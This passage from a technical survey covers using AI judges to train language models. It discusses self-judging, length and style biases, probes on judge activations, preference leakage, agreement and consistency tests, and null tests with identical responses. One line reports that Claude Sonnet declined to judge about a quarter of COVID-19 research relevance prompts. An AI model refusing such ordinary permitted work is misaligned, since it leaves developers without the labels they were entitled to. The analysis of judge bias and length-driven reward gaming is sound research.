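Young's example uses two dimensions. True safety is $v^*=(1,0)$, the policy writes along $w=(0.1,\,0.995)$, and the judge prefers responses along $v_c=(0.95,\,0.31)$. The policy starts out almost indifferent to safety, with a safety component of only 0.1. Training with $\lambda=1$ moves it to $(1.05,\,1.305)$, or $(0.63,\,0.78)$ when scaled to length one, which raises the safety component to 0.63. If the judging prompt selected the direction $(-0.8,\,0.6)$ instead, the trained policy would prefer unsafe responses.

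The same model also implies, though Young does not stress it, that training can improve safety even when the judge has no special insight. Suppose the judge prefers exactly what the policy would write anyway, so that $v_c=w$. Training then changes $w$ to $(1+\lambda)w$, which strengthens the policy's existing tendencies without changing their direction. In the example, safety still improves because $w$ points slightly the right way, but only by about a tenth as much as with the better judge. A judge with knowledge that doesn't show in the policy's writing makes the gain larger, but the formula doesn't require one. This resembles the explanations of random rewards in which the policy gains by favouring its own habits. A successful self-judged run is therefore not by itself evidence for latent values.

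The hypothesis implies a limit on what a model can gain from its own judgments. The noise in the first assumption stands for whatever the model's representation misses. If the representation's correlation with true safety is $\rho$ (here not the GRPO ratio), even the best judging prompt achieves only a fraction $\rho$ of the gain possible with perfect knowledge when choosing between two responses. The rest has to come from people or another model. Young cites as support the finding in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that larger judges do better, reasoning that larger models represent values more accurately.

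The weak point is Young's assumption that a well-designed prompt selects a direction close to $v^*$, since the gap between judging and writing follows almost directly from it. The approximation for small $\lambda$ also matches practice poorly, because the usual $\beta$ of 0.1 gives $\lambda=10$. A linear model can't handle qualities that are best in moderation, such as length or caution, because the right direction depends on where the policy already is. Young acknowledges the first and last of these limits and reports no new experiments. The existing evidence, such as the single refusal direction other researchers found in models before any safety training, fits the hypothesis but doesn't show whether it explains the gains from self-judging.

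### Self-judging against larger judges

If a policy's own verdicts are good enough, using a larger judge instead should help little. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of judge when training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on open-ended medical and scientific questions. The self-judge was a frozen copy of the policy from before training, and it marked each item in a rubric true or false for each response.

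Grad2Reward also divides the reward among the tokens of the response. It calculates how strongly each token influenced the judge's answer and gives more of the reward to more influential tokens. A different, larger model, Qwen3-30B, graded the trained policies.

| Judge during training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 | |
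| The policy itself, 1.5B | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.3 | +10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.3 | 36.6 | 55.6 | 43.1 | +10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7 | 34.5 | 56.8 | 43.6 | +10.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 45.9 | 36.3 | 55.4 | 43.5 | +11.0 |

A 30B judge, 20 times the policy's size, added about 0.7 points on average over self-judging, so self-judging achieved about 94% of the larger judge's gain. The 30B judge may have had an advantage because it comes from the same family and size class as the grader. How the method used the verdicts mattered more than the choice of judge. Standard GRPO, with one reward per response, improved the policy by 7.4 points, almost three points less than the token-level version.

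Some of the gain depends on which model does the grading. When Mistral-Small-3.2-24B graded, the self-judged policy gained about 7.5 points on average. Both graders used rubrics, as the judge did in training, so a policy that learned to satisfy rubric items would score well with either.

The rubrics also weaken the claim that the policy improved by its own potential alone. They came with the datasets and specified what the judge should look for in each response. Checking whether an answer meets a stated criterion is much easier than knowing which criteria matter, and a 1.5B model may do it nearly as well as a 30B one. The experiment supports using small judges for tasks that have good rubrics, but it is much weaker evidence for using them when the judge must decide what makes an answer good, as in an ordinary pairwise comparison.

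The comparison also lacks a random-reward run. The four judges produced nearly equal gains, which could mean that all of them were adequate or that much of the gain didn't depend on their verdicts. The first explanation is more likely, because these policies answer medical questions and aren't known to respond to random rewards. A control with the same rubrics and shuffled verdicts would show which is right.

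### Where the policy cannot correct itself

The case for self-judging depends on a model being able to recognise a good answer it wouldn't have written. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) finds that this ability weakens where it would help the policy most.

They took strong responses to difficult questions and planted one error in each, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. Models then tried to improve each damaged response, once with a hint describing the fix and once without. In the resulting pairs, the revision with the hint had repaired the error and the other had not, so the right verdict was known. A judge could choose either revision or declare a tie.

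In a test of whether a model judges revisions better when it can repair the error itself, Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of revisions written by the smaller Qwen3-8B. It chose the correct revision 87.7% of the time on questions where it could repair the error without a hint, and 72.2% of the time on questions where it needed one. If ties count as errors and the quality gap is the same in both groups, then by the product formula its verdicts on the second group provide about 40% less signal.

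Self-judging showed the same weakness. On pairs where Qwen3-8B had repaired the error only with a hint, it picked the right revision 67.6% of the time, compared with about 81% for the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the revisions, both judges were right about 54% of the time. Here a larger judge helped only when it was much stronger than the policy, which may be another reason judge size mattered so little once a rubric was available.

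Judges can err because of differences in style as well as lack of knowledge. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed a judge the original response beside the damaged one, with almost nothing else changed, it preferred the original at least 96.6% of the time. It did worse when the texts also differed in other ways. Revisions written without the hint contained more style changes, and the judge often preferred them even though the error was still there. Questions whose answers a model can't repair may also be harder for anyone to judge, so the link between repairing and judging need not mean that one ability causes the other.

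These verdicts were never used to train a policy. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the same problem to appear in training, and the results on hard problems in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* are consistent with that. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B for 50 steps on only the 1,758 problems it mostly failed. Their judge scored both the final answer and how far the solution got before its first error. MATH500 accuracy rose by 1.9 points with the judge and 3.1 points with the answer key, though the difference is not significant with one seed. On these hard problems, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy became more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but the share of problems it solved at least once in four attempts stayed at 85%.

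## Length, style and other things a judge's labels carry

A policy trained on a judge's labels can do far better than one trained on random labels, even if a simple rule would have trained it just as well. If a judge picks the longer response 75% of the time, for example, the policy may mostly learn to write longer responses. Unlike source labels, a rule about the text itself, such as "prefer the longer response", also works when the policy wrote both responses.

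Researchers test for this by training a second policy on the same prompts and responses, with the same method, but with labels from the rule instead of the judge. They then compare the two policies. The rule's labels cost almost nothing. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) sampled two responses to each GSM8K or MATH problem and always marked the shorter one as chosen, whether or not its answer was right, so it needed neither a judge nor an answer key.

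Counting how often the rule agrees with the judge is a useful first check, but it can't replace the training run, because a policy or reward model can learn a pattern strongly from labels that follow it only a little more than half the time.

### Training on length alone

The best-known test of this kind comes from RLHF. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained Llama-7B policies on three preference datasets. WebGPT has human labels on long answers to questions, Stack ranks technical answers by upvotes, and RLCD labels responses by the instruction that produced them. For each dataset, they trained a reward model on the labels and then a policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method older than GRPO. In the control, the reward depended only on a response's length:

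$$R^*(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

The target length $L$ was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A response of exactly $L$ tokens gets a reward of 1, and a response half that length gets 0.5. The team also tried sampling eight responses from the SFT model and keeping the longest, with no further training. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, with average lengths in tokens in brackets.

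| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only, no penalty for leaving the SFT model | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT responses | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

If the gain is the win rate above 50%, the share of the gain that the learned reward adds over the length-only control is 25% on WebGPT and slightly negative on the other two datasets. With 500 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the learned reward has no clear advantage over the control on any of the three datasets.

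The human evaluators were simulated by language models, which may have favoured long responses. A preference for length can't fully explain the results, because on WebGPT the length-only policy beat the longest-of-eight method with shorter responses. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for diverging from the SFT model discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its responses by adding description. Length-only training therefore changed more than length, and a random-reward run would show how much of that change depended on the length reward.

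They also compared the learned rewards of responses of similar length before and after ordinary PPO. Improvement within groups of similar length made up only 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The preference labels depended much less on length. The longer response was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, yet the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72 among responses to the same prompt. The examples that reward models learned with confidence were mostly those in which the longer response was preferred, which may be how a weak tendency in the labels became a strong one in the reward.

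On Stack, the team then balanced the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often. The resulting policy wrote responses averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's, and beat the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time. So the Stack labels contained useful information besides length, which the original reward model had captured poorly. The same balancing failed on RLCD, where the reward model's scores still correlated closely with length and the new policy won only 44% of comparisons with the ordinary one.

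### Newer rules and newer judges

No recent work seems to have trained one policy on an AI judge's labels and another on a length rule's labels for the same pairs. *BLEUBERI* (2025) tests a more informative rule than length, the machine translation metric BLEU, which scores a response by how many short word sequences it shares with a reference answer. The paper selected difficult prompts and used BLEU directly as the GRPO reward. Across three base models and four instruction-following benchmarks, the resulting policies were competitive with policies trained on a reward model's scores, and human evaluators found the two about equally good.

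However, BLEU needs a good reference answer for every prompt, and another model often has to write it. Using BLEU removes the need for a judge but often still depends on a model that writes good answers, so the result fits the earlier finding that a strong model's text can be as useful as its judgments.

Recent judges still have length preferences, but some favor longer responses and others shorter ones. GPT-4o's labels led to longer responses in the experiment by Geng and colleagues, while in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, the judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, chose the shorter response in 68% of the pairs on which its two passes agreed. The prompts specified essays of about 300 Chinese characters, and DPO on the judge's labels made the policy's essays much too short.

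| Training data | Median length, in characters |
|---|---|
| None | 237 |
| 89 judged pairs | 151 |
| 240 judged pairs | 75 |
| 90 judged pairs with nearly equal lengths | 121 |
| 240 judged pairs, SFT term with weight 0.3 | 173 |
| 240 judged pairs, SFT term with weight 0.1 | 156 |

The run on 240 pairs also had more training steps than the run on 89, so the extra pairs may not be the only reason for the collapse. Matching the lengths of the two responses in each pair to within 30 characters didn't solve the problem. The judge still chose the shorter response in 62% of such pairs, and the conversational style it preferred also tends to be brief. Adding an SFT term on the chosen responses worked better. With a weight of 0.1, it restored part of the length and kept the improvement in style, which a weight of 0.3 removed.

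Always choosing the shorter response would have matched 68% of these labels, but the study didn't train a policy on that rule. There is some evidence that the policy trained on 89 pairs learned more than brevity. It still won 76.5% of the 16 test comparisons in which the two essays differed in length by at most 100 characters, counting ties as half, although 100 characters is a large difference in essays this short.

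### Reading a preference from a judge's internal states

A judge whose verdict follows length may still have better information in its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) looked for this information in open-weight models. Their main test was the adversarial part of LLMBar, a set of human-labelled pairs in which the response that looks better is worse. Fifty judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time on average, even after averaging over both response orders. A rule that always prefers the shorter response agreed with them 79.9% of the time.

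They ran each judge on a pair and recorded its activations at every layer, at the point where it was about to answer. They then applied the model's own output step to each layer as if it were the last. This gives a provisional verdict $v_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$, again averaged over both orders. A small classifier, called a probe, combines them:

$$\Pr(\text{A is better})=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_\ell w_\ell\,v_\ell\Big)$$

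Human labels determine the weights $w_\ell$ and the constant $b$, and the judge doesn't change. For a judge with 40 layers, the probe learns only 41 numbers. The probe was right on 75.8% of pairs it hadn't seen, and a second probe that read a compressed form of the activations directly was right on 84.6%.

Since the shorter response is usually better on LLMBar, a probe could do well by learning length. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore described each pair by nine surface features, including length, position and formatting. They found the best linear prediction of the probe's inputs from those features and subtracted it:

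$$\tilde h=h-\hat B s$$

Here $h$ holds the probe's inputs, $s$ the surface features and $\hat B$ the fitted coefficients. The residual, $\tilde h$, has no linear relationship with any of the nine features in the data used for the fit. A probe trained on $\tilde h$ was right 68.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% with shuffled labels, so a little over half of the second probe's advantage over chance remained. On pairs balanced for length, a probe scored 68.4% and the judges' verdicts scored 48.2%.

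The subtraction can't remove features that nobody measured, such as tone, or effects that aren't linear. Where good responses tend to be short, it removes some information about quality along with length.

How much a probe helps depends on how strongly length predicts the human labels. A classifier that used only length was 96% accurate on RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, and 80% accurate on LLMBar, and the probes improved most on the judges' verdicts on these two sets. On Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, length did not predict the human labels, and the first probe did slightly worse than the order-averaged verdict. Removing length bias also does not necessarily add information. Mukherjee and Sitaram eliminated the judges' length bias by deleting the direction in the activations that represents length, but the judges' agreement with human labels did not change.

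To test whether better labels train better policies, they used DPO to train small policies on the same pairs, labelled by the judge, the first probe or humans. They then measured the policies' accuracy on held-out pairs with human labels.

| Pairs and judge | Policy | Verdicts | Probe labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Qwen 7B | 1.5B | 46.3% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| LLMBar, Qwen 7B | 3B | 62.5% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
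| RewardBench 2, Qwen 7B | 1.5B | 90.6% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 9B | 1.5B | 94.0% | 95.1% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench 2, Qwen 7B | 3B | 92.3% | 93.4% | 96.3% |

Mukherjee and Sitaram count the probe as the winner in four of the five settings, because another run of the last setting showed no difference. The two LLMBar differences are large, but each was measured on a small test set (80 pairs for the 1.5B policy).

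This comparison doesn't show that the policies learned anything beyond which length to prefer. The probe that supplied the labels still had access to surface features. A rule based on length alone scores about 80% on LLMBar, slightly above the policies trained on probe labels, and 96% on RewardBench 2, about the same as the policies trained on human labels, so a policy could have reached these scores by learning length alone. Training a policy on the length rule's labels would settle the question, but nobody has reported doing this. The scores also measure how accurately the policies rank existing responses, which is weak evidence of how well they write.

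### Judges that weigh the same qualities differently

Many qualities besides length can sway a judge's verdict. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked four judges to rate models' responses on five criteria as well as overall. Across the models, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. In another test, they altered one model's responses and had GPT-4o mini score them again. Changing one important fact in each response cut the score by 13%, while compressing the responses cut it by 63% and making them sarcastic cut it by 96%.

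These results suggest that the 2024 judges' ratings depended more on style than on factual accuracy, but the comparison is uneven because sarcasm affects every sentence of a response, while one wrong fact leaves most of it intact. The judges also gave all their ratings together, so a good overall impression may have raised the style score rather than the other way around.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by asking about each attribute separately. Its 21 judges compared 50,013 pairs of responses overall and on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. After excluding two judges with severe order effects, the team found that when two judges preferred different responses, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For one pair of home-workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which was better, but all 19 rated the second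 plan more specific, and all 18 that judged insight consistently rated the first more insightful.

Cao and colleagues then estimated how much each attribute counted for each judge. They used a formula like the probe's, but with attribute judgements as inputs:

$$\Pr(\text{judge } j \text{ prefers A})\approx\sigma\big(b_j+\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{d}_j\big)$$

The list $\mathbf{d}_j$ records which response judge $j$ favoured on each attribute, and $\mathbf{w}_j$ holds the judge's weights for those attributes. A judge's weights were almost the same when the team estimated them from different halves of the data. The average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.61, and 0.58 when the team estimated every judge's weights from the same attribute judgements. For example, Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma 3 27B gave more to empathy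 than to correctness.

Judges disagree partly because they weight attributes differently and partly because they judge the attributes themselves differently. When judges preferred different responses, they agreed only 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy and 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct. But when Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute judgements and fitted new weights to each dataset's reference labels, average agreement with those labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. The right weights also depend on the dataset. More verbose responses tended to win in one dataset and lose in another, so a length rule that works on one could do harm on the other.

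Citations in scientific answers are a more specific example. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, compared researchers' preferences on 12,249 pairs with those of four open judges. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which is high when a response spreads its citations evenly over many sources. Their regression, which also controlled for response length and unique content, estimates how much a response's chance of winning changes when its lead on one feature grows by one standard deviation.

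For the researchers, greater diversity raised that chance by 1.8 points and more citations lowered it by 3.5. All four judges favoured diversity more strongly, by 5.2 to 7.5 points, although they couldn't open the sources and the researchers could. The judges differed on the number of citations. Extra citations lowered the chance by 12.8 points with Skywork-Critic-70B and by 2.1 with Llama 3.3 70B, but had no clear effect with Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3 30B. Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer responses, while length had little effect on Skywork-Critic's decisions. Adding an instruction against length bias left at least 97% of each judge's decisions unchanged.

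Neither study trained policies on these judges' labels, but differences like these mean that labels from two equally accurate judges can train different policies. In an invented dataset, the better response is both more accurate and warmer in 60% of pairs, more accurate but colder in 20%, and warmer but less accurate in the other 20%. If one judge always picks the more accurate response and another always picks the warmer one, both are right 80% of the time, but they disagree on 40% of pairs. A policy trained on the first judge's labels learns to favor accuracy over warmth, and one trained on the second's learns the reverse.

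*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) found that labels can also pass on traits of the judge that are unrelated to the quality of the responses.

### When the evaluator shares the judge's taste

Using the same judge to label and evaluate inflates the share of the gain credited to its labels, which can look large even when the true share is zero. Suppose a judge's labels and a length rule's labels both raise a policy's quality by 3 points, but the judge's labels also raise its fit to the judge's taste by 4 points and the rule's by only 1. The judge would measure gains of 7 and 4, and the 3-point difference would give its labels a 43% share of the gain, although they improved quality no more than the rule's labels did.

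*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures a related bias that passes through text. It defines preference leakage as an inflated score that arises because the evaluator is related to the model that wrote the training data. The two may be the same model or belong to the same family, or one may have been fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote responses to the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of a base model, called a student, on each set of responses. All three models then judged the students against each other. A student's related judge is the model that wrote its training responses. For each student, Li and colleagues compared the win rate from the related judge with the average of the win rates from the related judge and an unrelated one. If the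 related judge gives a student a 60% win rate and the unrelated judge gives it 40%, the average is 50%, and the related judge's figure is 20% above it. The leakage score averages this percentage over the two students in a pair.

| Models that wrote the data and judged | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
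| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Two judges can be biased and still have a score near zero. If GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B favored the same features, each would overrate the other's student as much as its own, and the score wouldn't measure their shared bias. The large scores in both pairs with Gemini would also fit this explanation.

The students here trained on a model's writing, not its verdicts, so these percentages don't apply to preference labels. The closest evidence for labels is the earlier experiment with hospital summaries, in which the verifier's share was much larger when the verifier did the evaluation than when GPT-4o did.

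Using an evaluator from another developer reduces the problem but may not remove it. In Cao and colleagues' data, two judges typically have quite similar priorities, even though their weights are far from identical. Models from the same family can also differ in their priorities, as the two Gemma models do. Comparing the attribute weights of the training judge and the evaluator would check more directly whether the evaluator is independent.

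## Measuring the quality and contribution of AI feedback

Training a policy and its controls is the surest way to find out how useful a judge's labels are, but it is also the most expensive. Most developers start by testing the judge alone, which takes a few hundred verdicts. They can identify bad judges this way, but the tests are less reliable for choosing between good ones, because the judge with the best test score doesn't always produce the best policy.

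### Agreement with human labels

The most common test is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which the judge and a human label favour the same response. Some agreement happens by chance, so researchers often add Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater gives each answer. If people call 90% of statements true and a judge calls all of them true, the two agree 90% of the time, but $p_e$ is also 90%, so $\kappa$ is zero.

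Kappa depends on how the researcher codes the verdicts. GPT-4o agreed with the source labels of Geng and colleagues on 80.5% of pairs. If the verdicts are coded as "first response" or "second response", with the responses in random order, chance agreement is 50% and $\kappa$ is 0.61. If the same verdicts are coded as "larger model" or "smaller model", the source labels never vary, so chance agreement is 80.5% and $\kappa$ is zero.

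Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges, including several models from 2026, on four tasks with human labels.

| Task | Always giving the commonest answer | Best of 25 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Is this statement accurate? | 50.0% | 96.0% |
| Which passage is more relevant? | 50.0% | 89.9% |
| Which response is better? | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| How coherent is this summary, from 1 to 5? | 34.8% | 45.2% |

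Current judges are good at choosing between two answers but poor at exactly matching human ratings on a five-point scale. On coherence, only six of the 25 judges reached 40%. This is partly because each human rating is a rounded average of three annotators' scores, and a judge that is one point off gets no credit.

The 89.2% on preferences was measured on easy cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues used only comparisons where a clear majority of annotators agreed, and the annotators were unanimous on three quarters of them. A judge will do worse on near-ties, though these matter less for training.

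### Hard pairs with a known answer

Human votes are a poor standard when the annotators can't tell which answer is right. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) therefore built pairs of responses to difficult questions with known answers. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once, and paired a right response with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both responses, their style reveals little about which is right. Automatic checkers sometimes reject a right answer because of its formatting, so the team dropped responses on which the checker and a second model disagreed. This left 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

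Each judge sees every pair in both orders. It gets credit for picking the right response twice, or once with a tie the other time, and a changed verdict counts as an error. Low scores are hard to interpret under this rule because the score expected from chance depends on how a judge guesses. Tan and colleagues put random guessing at 50%, which fits a judge that guesses once per pair and gives the same answer in both orders. A judge that guesses separately each time would score 25%, and one that always picks the first response would score zero. Claude 3 Haiku's 33% therefore doesn't show that it did worse than chance.

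GPT-4o scored 56.6% with the better of two prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%, and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 80.9% at its highest effort setting. These models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

Judging was hardly easier than solving. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two scores were within half a percentage point of each other. But GPT-4o's results differed by subject. It was much better at judging mathematics than at solving it (75.0% against 58.9%), and much worse at judging code than at writing it (59.5% against 73.8%).

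Judges also did badly on their own responses. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a second set of 270 pairs in the same way, its score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. These results are a reason to test a policy on its own responses before using it as its own judge. The way the questions were selected exaggerates the problem, though, because every pair comes from a question that the model writing the responses sometimes gets wrong.

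### Swapping, repeating and rewording

Consistency tests need no labels. The usual test shows the judge each pair of responses in both orders and counts how often its verdict changes. Suppose a judge picks the better response 90% of the time when it comes first and 70% when it comes second. If the two verdicts are independent, the judge is right in both orders on 63% of pairs, wrong in both on 3%, and changes its verdict on the other 34%. Its average accuracy is 80%, but that figure doesn't show how often the verdict changes with the order.

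Bellibatlu and colleagues also gave each judge the same prompt twice, and then a reworded prompt that asked for the same decision, such as "Is the following statement accurate?" instead of "Is this statement factually correct?" They measured how much lower agreement was between wordings than between repeats, so that ordinary randomness in the judge's output didn't count as sensitivity to wording. Rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points on coherence, 5.7 on factual accuracy, 4.5 on preference and 3.4 on relevance. Much of the coherence drop comes from the five-point scale, since it shrinks to 7.4 points when the ratings are reduced to high and low.

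The subtraction can hide the effect of rewording when a judge is already inconsistent. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with itself on only 63% of repeated coherence ratings, so low that rewording appeared not to reduce agreement further. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results where repeat agreement is below 90%. Repeat agreement also depends on the software around the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its coherence ratings 99.8% of the time through a direct connection, but only 68.4% of the time inside an agent program that sent items in batches.

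A rough calculation converts repeat agreement into lost training signal. Let $e$ be the probability that any one verdict departs from the judge's usual one, and assume it is the same for every pair. Two verdicts then agree with probability $r=1-2e(1-e)$. Random flips leave a share $1-2e$ of DPO's initial signal, and a little algebra gives

$$1-2e=\sqrt{2r-1}$$

A judge that agrees with itself 90% of the time keeps about 89% of the signal, and one that agrees 75% of the time keeps about 71%. The real loss is probably smaller. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an earlier study of twelve judges in which position bias was strongest when the two responses were close in quality, and a wrong label does the least harm on those pairs.

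What consistency can't reveal is a stable mistake. A judge that always picks the longer response never changes its verdict.

Claude Sonnet declined to judge about a quarter of the relevance prompts, which came from a collection of COVID-19 research, while most other judges declined none. A pipeline that silently drops declined prompts trains the policy on less medical text than its developers intended.

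### Identical and equally good responses

A null test gives the judge two responses of equal quality and counts how often it still prefers one. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) borrow the term for the small current that light sensors produce even in darkness. They tested each judge on 102 pairs from RewardBench 2 and on two identical copies of the better response from each pair, under both neutral and stricter instructions.

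| Judge | Instructions | Preferences between identical texts | Right | Tie | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 168 | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 120 | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 178 | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 162 | 14 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Neutral | 2 of 102 | 182 | 12 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Strict | 0 of 102 | 177 | 15 | 12 |

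The last three columns count verdicts on the real pairs, two per pair, with one unreadable answer left out. A judge can pass the identical-text test by calling everything a tie, and the strict version of Qwen2.5-32B moved partway toward doing this. The only one of these six versions that preferred one of two identical texts also got the most real pairs right. Zero such preferences out of 102 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 2.9%.

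The strict instructions could be better or worse for training, depending on whether the developer is short of pairs to label or of training budget. Suppose the pipeline discards ties and all the quality gaps are equal. Qwen2.5-32B then gives 133 more correct labels than wrong ones with neutral instructions and 104 more with strict ones, so the neutral instructions yield more from a fixed set of pairs. But the strict instructions yield more per label kept, with a net of 0.76 correct labels compared with 0.66 for the neutral ones. A developer with plenty of prompts and a fixed training budget might therefore prefer the strict judge, even though it failed the study's test of usefulness.

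Identical texts are an easy test. Usami and colleagues also wrote 60 pairs of different answers that met the same requirements from a checklist, and presented them in both orders. The share of verdicts that named a winner splits into three parts:

$$\text{preferences}=\text{same response twice}+\text{same position twice}+\tfrac12\,(\text{one preference, one tie})$$

Llama 3.1 8B named a winner every time, but on 58 of the 60 pairs it chose the response in the same position in both orders. Qwen2.5-14B named a winner almost every time and preferred the same response in both orders on 27 pairs. Qwen2.5-32B named a winner in 26% of verdicts and never preferred the same response in both orders.

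Qwen2.5-14B's result is arguably the most worrying for training, although Llama's looks worse. A preference for a position becomes random noise if the pipeline shuffles the order of the responses, but a stable preference between equally good responses is a matter of taste that a policy can learn. It isn't necessarily an error, since the checklist may have left out something that makes one response better.

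Three newer judges passed a harder version of this test, which used 96 pairs of differently written programs that gave the same output on every permitted input. All three rated every pair a tie, in both orders and under both sets of instructions. The programs were short and came from only eight templates, so this is weak evidence about long answers in ordinary prose.

A judge with a good average can also be weak in one category. On 485 further pairs, one version of Qwen3.5-35B never preferred either of two identical texts, and with strict instructions, 79.7% of its verdicts on real pairs were correct. On pairs that tested precise instruction-following, it was right only 37.7% of the time, counting ties as misses.

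### Rules that ignore the content

A judge's accuracy means little without a comparison to the accuracy of a rule that ignores the meaning of the text, such as "pick the first response", "pick the longer one" or "pick the one that shares more words with the question". Testing these rules on the same labelled pairs takes almost no effort.

In the human votes that JudgeSense draws on, annotators chose the longer response in about 70% of usable comparisons. A judge that scored 75% on that data could be adding very little beyond a preference for length. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore selected pairs so that the longer response wins exactly half the time, and showed each pair in both orders. On the resulting benchmark, the position rule scores 50.0%, and the length rule scores 50.8% on preferences and 48.2% on relevance. The word-overlap rule scores 54.0% on relevance, with an interval from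 47.8% to 60.0%, so word overlap may still be a slight clue to the correct answer.

Such clues are easy to create by accident. In an earlier version of JudgeSense, which its authors withdrew, the right answer always came first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. While rebuilding it, they tried to make the wrong passages tempting by choosing ones that shared many words with the question. Those passages then shared more words with the question than the right ones did, so a judge could succeed by picking the passage with less overlap.

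A judge can't earn a high score on a balanced benchmark by relying on a shortcut such as preferring longer responses. To find out whether the judge uses that shortcut, a developer can compare its accuracy on pairs where the longer response is better with its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is. For example, a judge might be right on 95% of the first group and 60% of the second. Its overall accuracy would be 84.5% on data where longer responses win 70% of the time, and 77.5% on balanced data, but the 35-point difference between the groups is better evidence of the shortcut than either overall figure. A developer can measure this difference on a labelled sample of the actual training pairs, though only for shortcuts that someone has thought to test.

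### Training policies with differently prompted judges

All of these tests leave open whether a better judge produces a better policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measured both. The team overlaps with the one behind *Grad2Reward* and used the same kinds of medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO and eight responses per question. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the larger GPT-OSS-20B. For a rubric with weights $w_k$, the reward was

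$$r=\frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k,0)}$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if the judge marks item $k$ as met and 0 if not. Items that describe faults have negative weights.

In the default protocol, the judge sees one rubric item at a time, writes a short critique, and then answers true or false. Zhang and colleagues changed one part of this protocol at a time. They replaced the true-or-false answer with a rating from 0 to 10, moved the critique after the verdict or removed it, and had the judge mark the whole rubric in a single call. They graded the trained policies on four test sets with GPT-OSS-120B. They measured the judges' accuracy by comparing their verdicts on stored responses with the combined verdicts of GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

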